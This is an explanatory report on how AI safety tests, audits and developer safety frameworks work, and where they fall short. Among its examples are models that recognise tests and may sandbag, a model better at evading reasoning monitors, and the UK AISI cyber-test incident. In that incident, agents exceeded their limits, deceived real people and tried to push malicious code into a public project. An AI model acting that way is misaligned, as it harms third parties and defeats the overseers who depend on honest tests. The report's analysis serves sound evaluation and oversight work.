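A reported failure rate of 0% should also come with the number of cases tested, because zero failures in 30 cases is much weaker evidence of a low failure rate than zero in 3,000.

Suppose testers make n attempts to jailbreak a model and none succeeds. If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which all n would fail only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%.

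Attackers can try more than once, so a 1% success rate per attempt understates their overall chance of success. Across 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
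| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The right-hand column is a worst case that the test cannot exclude, and the real rate might be far lower.

OpenAI's jailbreak figure for Astra differs because some attempts did get past the model, which failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If every attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would get through at least once 59% of the time. But 8.5% is an average, so it could also mean that 8.5% of the requests always work and the rest never do. A beginner who kept repeating one bad prompt would then get nowhere, while anyone who copied a good one would get through on the first try. Results broken down by prompt would show which of these is closer to the truth. The figure also measures only refusals. OpenAI's filters and account monitoring may stop some of what the model lets through, and an answer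 that gets through may not be useful.

Real attackers read each refusal and change the next prompt, so their attempts aren't independent and their chances improve with practice. If an attacker's chance of success starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is more than 99%. It would be 9.5% if the chance on each attempt stayed at 0.1%. Attackers also share working prompts, so others can succeed without repeating the failures.

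The testers' own attempts may not be independent either. Three hundred rewordings of one role-play trick test roughly one idea, so putting n = 300 into the formula makes the safeguard look far better tested than it is. OpenAI also uses regression tests, which repeat jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer work. These are worth doing, but they cannot establish an upper limit on how often new attacks succeed, because the developer already knew about the old ones. However, a developer that monitors its accounts may ban an attacker long before the hundredth attempt, in which case the 63% is too high.

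The same calculation gives a lower bound when every attempt succeeds. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%, at the same level of confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 12 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. All the runs were on one network, though, so they are good evidence that the Astra models can reliably beat Zero Energy but much weaker evidence about how many other networks they could beat.

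### When the model suspects a test

Trusting a test result means assuming that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. That assumption was already doubtful in October 2025, when Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. The model told safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." According to the highlights Mowshowitz reproduced from OpenAI's November 2026 system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

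The disclosure matters most for claims about how a model tends to behave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers observe misbehaviour in 2% of all tests. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, they observe 0.5%. The reported rate would fall by a factor of four although users were no safer. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. He may be right about the direction, but signs that a model recognised a test don't show how much, if at all, it changed its behaviour.

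Awareness affects claims about ability differently, casting much more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. A model that suspects a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises this possibility about OpenAI's biological tests, on some of which the new model's scores fell slightly. Nothing he cites establishes that it happened, and small drops have more ordinary explanations. Still, a low score from a test-aware model is weaker evidence that the ability is missing. A success is more reliable evidence. The Astra models could not have taken over Zero Energy without the ability to do so, whatever they believed about the situation.

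Testers can report only the signs of awareness they detect, such as a remark in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also reported that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read this reasoning. Fewer signs of awareness in a future card could therefore mean that the model suspects less or that it writes less down. More realistic tests might help, since a model should find tests based on ordinary work harder to tell apart from real use than staged dilemmas. The September card for Astra includes a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

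### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, to make omissions like these easier to spot. Medicine has had a comparable checklist for years, the CONSORT guidelines on reporting clinical trials. The first version of STREAM, published in August 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

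- **Threat relevance** (3 criteria) covers which danger the test concerns, what score would show that the ability is present or absent, and an example question.
- **Test construction and grading** (9) covers the number and type of questions, how the authors set the marking rules, and how reliably people or models applied them.
- **Elicitation** (3) covers the model version, the active safeguards and the effort that went into drawing out the ability.
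- **Performance** (3) covers average or maximum scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline** (5) covers how people performed on the same test or, if nobody measured that, why not and what the developer used instead.
- **Interpretation** (5) covers the overall conclusion, what evidence would have overturned it, forecasts, the time allowed to study the results before release, and any disagreement over their meaning.

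Some criteria are alternatives, so a single test normally has to meet about 20 of them. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for partial compliance and nothing otherwise. To earn full marks for reporting safeguards, a developer must name the safeguards that were on and either describe how hard its testers tried to get round them or explain why they didn't try. Under the last criterion, developers should report disagreements such as the chemists' conflicting ratings of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic included in its September card.

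The criterion about what a score would prove is perhaps the most useful. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a developer sets a threshold of 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test, the level of an undergraduate in science or engineering. It registers in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence against expert ability, while a score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to further testing. This prevents the developer from dismissing the test after a score of 65%. The baseline matters because without it, a reader could not tell whether 60% is the score of a novice or a specialist.

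STREAM measures how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it honestly. McCaslin and colleagues therefore advise against using a STREAM score to judge whether a model is safe. They also give credit only for what appears in the report itself, even if a separate paper describes the benchmark in full. This saves the reader from having to assemble the evidence from several places, though it seems harsh on developers who use well-documented public tests. It also exposes unannounced changes to a benchmark. For example, OpenAI once made a public benchmark on laboratory protocols harder by replacing its multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, and anyone comparing the new scores with the published ones would have underestimated the newer model.

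*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three came out before STREAM existed, so their scores reflect ordinary practice at the time, not a failure to comply. Before publishing STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues had five people grade two reports with a nearly final draft, then used their feedback to clarify the wording. STREAM remains a voluntary proposal that covers only ChemBio benchmarks. Its criteria would transfer fairly easily to cybersecurity, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, but staged attacks by human experts and trials that measure how much a model helps people would need additional criteria.

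### How much to publish

Test reports, like system cards, can contain details that help an attacker, such as prompts that get past a filter, the route through a hardened network or the name of the pathogen in a test question. Most of what a reader needs is less sensitive. For example, an attacker would not become more capable by learning that AISI made 12 runs with one model, switched the safeguards off and accidentally gave the model a foothold.

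STREAM gives developers two ways to handle sensitive material. A developer can black out parts of an example question, as McCaslin and colleagues do in a specimen that hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but still shows how long and technical a good answer must be. If the developer cannot publish certain details at all, it can give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report without losing marks for the omission. The statement's usefulness depends on its wording. "We received the list of jailbreaks" establishes only that a list exists, whereas "we repeated the attacks and consider them a serious attempt" gives the reader a judgement to use. An outsider cannot check either statement and has to trust the institute instead of the developer.

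Some figures help both defenders and attackers. A hospital's security staff can learn from a median cost of $168 how cheap such attacks could become, but a criminal may also conclude from it that Astra's safeguards are worth attacking. Publishing the figure seems right because it contains no method and defenders need time to prepare. The case for publishing a working jailbreak is much weaker, at least until the developer has fixed it.

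Publishing every test question would also spoil the test, because the questions could end up in the training data of later models, like the old flaws that led OpenAI to rebuild ExploitBench. STREAM's minimum of one example per test lets a reader judge the difficulty without revealing the other questions.

A developer can abuse secrecy by calling an embarrassing result hazardous. It is rarely dangerous to disclose the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the hours spent on elicitation and the human baseline, so a developer that withholds them on security grounds should have to explain the danger.

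## Outside testing and audit

A developer can describe a safety test in full and still have chosen an easy one, stopped looking for problems once the result was good, or released a different version of the model from the one it tested. Readers of a system card cannot detect any of this, and the company that wrote the card wants a good result. In a January interview with Fortune (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, compared AI with vacuum cleaners, whose buyers can rely on independent laboratories having tested the battery for fire risk. At the time, nobody required AI companies to report their tests to any particular standard.

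Outsiders check developers in four main ways. They measure what a model can do, attack its safeguards, audit whether the developer followed its own policy, or study questions they choose themselves.

| Check | What the outsider usually receives | Who usually pays | Who usually controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model with some or all filters off, often before release | A government or the developer | Tester and developer, by agreement |
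| Safeguard test | The model with filters on, sometimes with details of how they work | The developer, by contract or by a reward for each flaw, or a government | The developer, unless a government ran the test |
| Policy audit | Internal records, unredacted documents and staff interviews | The developer | The developer, within any limits the law sets |
| Independent research | The public product or an open-weight model | Universities, charities or the researchers themselves | The researchers, if the product's terms allow it |

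### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose outsiders want to check Model K, the invented model whose safeguards stopped 97% of attacks, according to its card. A capability tester who receives the model with its filters off can find out what an attacker would gain by getting past them, as AISI did with the Astra models. The tester can't check the 97% figure this way, because the filters are off.

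Testing before release gives the developer time to act on the results. AISI has tested Anthropic's models this way, including an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. But a developer may keep training a model after handing over a snapshot, so somebody has to confirm how far the released version differs from it. AISI pointed out in 2024 that government testers also have the advantage of being able to build what the state knows about national security threats into their tests.

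A safeguard tester who uses Model K through the public interface faces the same obstacles as a criminal. A successful attack shows that the safeguards can fail, but when an attack fails, the tester often can't tell whether the model refused, a filter blocked it or the company had already flagged the account. Giving the tester the filter's design speeds up the search for a working attack, so the test can approximate an attacker with months to spend. Even with full access, a tester can't show that every attack will fail.

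An auditor works mainly from records. If Model K's developer has promised to repeat its tests after every new filter build, the auditor can compare the release log with the test log and discover that build 119 went live a week before anyone tested it. A tester who can only chat with the model could not learn this. Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a manager overruling the safety team, if staff feel free to talk. Access this deep is rare, though after incidents in the summer of 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, transcripts and staff interviews over eight weeks. However, an audit that checks a company against its own policy cannot establish that the policy is adequate.

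Independent researchers can investigate questions that the developer and its hired testers overlooked or preferred to avoid. For example, a doctoral student could be the first to test Model K against attacks split across several accounts. However, the student would not know whether the developer had changed the filters partway through the study, and the developer might suspend the accounts before the study was finished.

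In Britain, closed models can be tested before release only if the developer consents. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to demand a model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). In the same month, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. Even if AISI reports honestly on the models it tests, it does not control which ones it receives.

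### "Trust but verify" and the Illinois audit

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, whose lead writer was Scott Singer, starts from the dilemma that early rules for fast-changing AI may fix the wrong practices in place, while waiting for better evidence may expose people to serious harm. California's approach of trusting companies and checking their claims is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. The approach came from an earlier expert report commissioned by California's governor, and SB 53 put it into law.

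So far, oversight relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. SB 53 requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but not to hire an auditor. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first of the three state laws to make developers pay for an annual independent audit, and reports that it passed despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

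According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied with its safety framework. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, adds that the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. A summary of the audit report and a redacted version of the full report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive them.

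Access to unredacted text may prove the most useful part of an outside audit. A developer can black out an embarrassing passage and cite trade secrets, and the public has no way to object. An auditor who has read the passage can at least tell whether that explanation is plausible.

The audit has limits. Because the developer writes the framework, a company that promises little can comply with all of it. The terms "substantially" and "reasonably necessary" are also open to dispute. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who still has a reason to want to be hired again next year despite the ban on financial interests. The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can pursue them. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with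 revenue of $500 million, the smallest that the audit duty covers.

### How much checking is behind the word "audited"

A report called an audit could be based on anything from a week of reading documents to a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. They range from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper proposes AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It comes from Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), with contributors from many other organisations, including UL Solutions, which tests electrical goods.

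The higher levels are a response to what Brundage calls the "Volkswagen problem" in a Lawfare conversation (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI company could likewise give testers a better-behaved version of its model than customers get. Partly for this reason, AVERI wants auditors to examine the organisation that builds the models as well as the models. An auditor with access to the company's servers could catch a swap by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested parameters with one taken from the public service. This comparison would not catch a model that itself detects tests and behaves differently during them, because its parameters are the same in both places.

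Illinois will need people who can do this work, and there are not many. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the organisations that have grown up around AISI with 12,500 British jobs, but those jobs cover all kinds of AI assurance, and probably few of the people in them could judge whether a test of bioweapons knowledge was serious. AISI recruits from the same small pool while paying less than the private sector. The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how small the pool is. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives SB 53 reports, and a member of its advisory group has gone to OpenAI. People who have worked at a frontier company understand its systems best, but many may still own shares in it, and the Illinois rule on financial interests could exclude them.

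Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for assurance firms and that the UK's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes already use, would lower the cost of starting such a firm. Certification would make it easier to find a competent auditor, but auditors take time to train, and the first Illinois audits are about a year away.

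### From a flaw report to a fix

Independent researchers who look for jailbreaks have to send prompts that the developer's terms forbid, so their accounts resemble an attacker's. The developer may close those accounts and could in principle sue the researchers, a risk that hired auditors do not run.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) for people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbour is harder to provide because criminals would claim it too. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

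Developers have only partly adopted these ideas. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear. Anthropic pays for reports of jailbreaks, but this doesn't necessarily protect someone who investigates a different problem, such as whether a model gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients.

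*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, a disclosure programme at each company that accepts reports of more than security bugs, and a shared centre that passes reports to every affected developer. Computer security has used a similar process, called coordinated disclosure, for decades. The finder keeps the details private while the company repairs the product, and the company accepts that the details will later be published.

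Suppose a doctoral student finds that a developer's language model writes exploit code when two accounts each ask for half of it. The student sends the developer the model and filter versions, the prompts and the number of attempts that succeeded. The developer's staff repeat the attack and decide how serious it is. They might update their monitoring within days to link accounts like these, and leave retraining for the next model version. Before installing the update, they check that it doesn't block too many system administrators, and they add the attack to their regression tests. The student tries the attack again and then publishes the findings.

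Repairing a language model may only make a flaw rarer, whereas a repaired bug in ordinary software is usually gone. When the student tries again, a trick that used to work nine times in ten might still work once in fifty, and the student and the developer have to agree whether that counts as fixed. The same prompts may also work on rival models, and without a shared centre the student would have to find the right contact at each company. If the model is open-weight, the developer can repair only the next release.

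### When the test itself does harm

Outside testers can endanger people who aren't involved in the test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, in the worst case by trying to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the investigation found no resulting harm, but that in several cases only an alert human prevented it.

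The test compared two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off, both common practice at the time, so no model had to break out of containment. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to complete the task. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, since some agents did the same with correct instructions.

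Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went wrong, as did one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is not a good estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual. The runs were also not fully independent, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left online.

The activity began on 25 July, three days before the first alert, and AISI stopped every run within an hour of that alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions in real time. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this failure was common to several incidents that summer: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation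 Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but agreed that live monitoring should have been running from the start.

AISI and Anthropic each published a review of the model's behaviour on 23 October. For its review, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI reran the scenario in simulation and questioned the model about it. AISI found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI saw similar results in other companies' models. It therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

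Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs, and Anthropic, too, found this model the most aggressive of those tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two reviews differ on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they more often realise that they are in a test. More simulations of the same kind will not settle this, since a model that recognises tests would pass them too. Neither review is independent, because AISI designed the test and Anthropic built the model. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR carry out an outside review.

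Responsibility divides fairly naturally according to what each organisation controlled. AISI chose the network settings, wrote the task and could stop the runs. It accepted that it had been too slow to revisit its judgement about internet access as models improved. Anthropic trained the model and let AISI run it without filters. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that earlier system cards had described a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A developer that knows of such a tendency should make sure the tester knows about it before the model is run without filters.

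Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and now asks testers to accept a set of conditions:

- The test runs in an isolated environment, with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from that environment, under close human supervision, so that the tester can repair any weakness.
- The tester confirms that the task has a legitimate solution.
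- The prompt states what the model may and may not do.
- A live monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model exceeds its limits.

Anthropic wants the limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies when someone has set up the network wrongly. Anthropic learned this from four incidents in which another tester connected Claude models to the internet by mistake. The models had been told they were offline, so they had reason to think that any system they reached was part of the simulation.

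UK AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it could resume most of its work. In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, issued *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which gives guidance to everyone who runs such tests. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, and recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and rehearsing the emergency shutdown.

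These measures mostly concern preventing and stopping an incident, but after stopping the runs, AISI also had to deal with people who had never agreed to take part. It notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left there and inform the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its account within a week. The three US state laws would not have required a testing body to do any of this, because their incident duties fall on developers. A contract for safeguards-off testing could fill the gap by naming who watches each run, who can stop it, and who must warn outsiders and how soon. But if the developer alone writes those terms, it can also use them as a respectable reason to turn away a tester whose findings it dislikes.

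## Safety frameworks and accountability: who must act on a result and who answers for it

A developer can release a model even after a tester reports that it helps beginners make nerve gas, unless a rule requires the developer to act on the finding. In a safety framework, the developer writes that rule before it has a finished product and a launch date to protect. Under the rule, if a test shows ability X, protection Y must be in place before step Z, which might be a public release, use inside the company or further training.

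The developer of Model K, the hypothetical model with the 97% filter, could promise that if the model can write working exploits for unknown flaws, the public will not have access to it until its filters stop 95% of attacks. An auditor could easily check that promise. Real frameworks leave more to judgement, so it matters who makes the decisions.

### OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025. When OpenAI published a separate document for regulators in May 2026, it wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The framework covers three areas of AI capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

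A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field.

Evidence gathering starts with automated tests because they are easy to run often. If the tests give cause for concern, slower work follows, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The results go into a capabilities report.

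A safeguards report must then show that refusals, filters, monitoring and security against theft "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated High must have these safeguards in place before release. A model rated Critical, as GPT-6 Astra was for cybersecurity, also needs protections during development.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides.

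*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) highlighted a clause that lets OpenAI "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

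The trigger for High protections is fairly concrete, and in July 2025 OpenAI applied them to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice. The framework is much vaguer about how much protection it requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the revision, argues that the safeguards sections set no level of assurance and therefore commit OpenAI to little. Depending on who reads the report, a filter that stops 97% of attacks and one that stops 99.9% could both "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

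The framework also covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible, according to The Decoder's summary of the revision. Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that this leaves out risks that nobody has yet named or learned to measure. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

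### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons resemble OpenAI's. Its threshold for AI systems that automate research is more unusual, and Anthropic has had trouble defining it. The worry is that such systems would speed up AI development until every other danger the policy covers arrived too quickly for anyone to prepare.

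Anthropic considers the threshold crossed in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times a competitive cost. In the second, AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the work. For the second case to count, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

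Twice the pace means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, so a developer would need roughly an 81-fold improvement in a single year to reach twice the pace. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve that, because twice the research effort doesn't always yield twice the progress.

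Version 3.4 settled how to treat AI tools that only offset a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose that without AI tools the yearly improvement would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI tools keep it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without them, since two years of 3-fold improvement also give 9-fold. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall pace hasn't risen and AI may go on merely offsetting the slowdown. That is defensible, but it means AI could account for half the pace of progress without crossing the threshold.

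Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI systems to search the logs for security threats and misconduct by staff or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and ambitious security research. A separate column of the policy lists what every developer should do. Under those recommendations, a developer must make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and its controls must bind all employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

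The company's own column therefore contains X and Y but hardly any Z. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in only two scenarios. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have such a model can make strong arguments for safety, and it has fallen behind them. Neither promise applies if some rivals are careless and close behind, which seems the most likely case, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause anyway.

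### The pause promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was firmer before version 3.0, which dropped an unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. In the 2025 version, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy obliged the company to pause if it could not put the required measures in place in time.

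Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The employee who led the rewrite adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

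Both can be right. A pause by one company might well do little good, but Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and it removed the promise before anyone had invoked it. The new policy added regular risk reports, which the old one did not require, and a plan for outside reviewers to publish their criticism of them. Overall, the changes make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing but harder to hold it to a particular action.

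### Who signs, and what they leave behind

Within a developer, several people handle a test result before anyone acts on it. Investigators can later use the written record from each stage to work out who knew what.

| Role | Anthropic | OpenAI | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing team | Subject experts assess the risks | Preparedness staff test abilities and safeguards | Draft risk report; capabilities and safeguards reports |
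| Internal reviewer | Staff look for gaps in the analysis | Safety Advisory Group | Written feedback; a recommendation |
| Person who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Approval of the report or release |
| Board level | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee | Notice of the decision, and any decision to overrule |

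Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who carries out the policy, interprets it and approves development and release decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. Normally the board and the trust receive a risk report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The board and the trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. This extra approval is sensible because that argument could justify almost any decision to go ahead.

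OpenAI's board committee can reverse management's decisions. In both companies, though, the person who makes the decision is also responsible for revenue, and the people who advise on the decision work for that person.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each release. A model released in between may get only a system card or a shorter analysis, as Mythos 5.1 did in September. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and they may be the best check on it, because they can compare the text with what they see at work. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. The board hears about these suspected breaches quarterly, and at once if one is confirmed and involves a material safety risk. Anthropic may then tell the public, but is not required to.

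### What becomes binding on publication

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. The penalty is up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can seek it. The RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will also require an outside audit of compliance.

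A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum would be $600 million. The state penalties apply per violation, but SB 53 does not specify whether a month without a promised filter counts as one violation or thirty.

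A company could break a promise in its well-known safety policy without breaching the framework that California's attorney general enforces, because the two can be separate documents. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's document for regulators applies only the "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk closes part of this gap, but it does not penalise statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

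### Protection for people who speak up

Regulators will rarely discover on their own that a developer skipped a test. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. In New York, employees can use the state's general whistleblower law.

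An engineer on the billing team who sees an alarming test result may fall outside the special protection in California's SB 53, which also does not cover giving documents to a journalist. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Whether any law protects people in that position depends on what they disclosed and to whom. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. This goes further than SB 53 on this point, but it is only a company's promise.

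### Liability and insurance

Fines go to the state, not to the hospital whose patient records the intruder copied. The hospital and its patients would have to sue under ordinary law, and would usually need to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. If the developer's published framework promised to test every filter build and the developer skipped build 119, their lawyer could present the skipped test as evidence of carelessness. The developer's lawyers can foresee this, so the developer may make vaguer promises.

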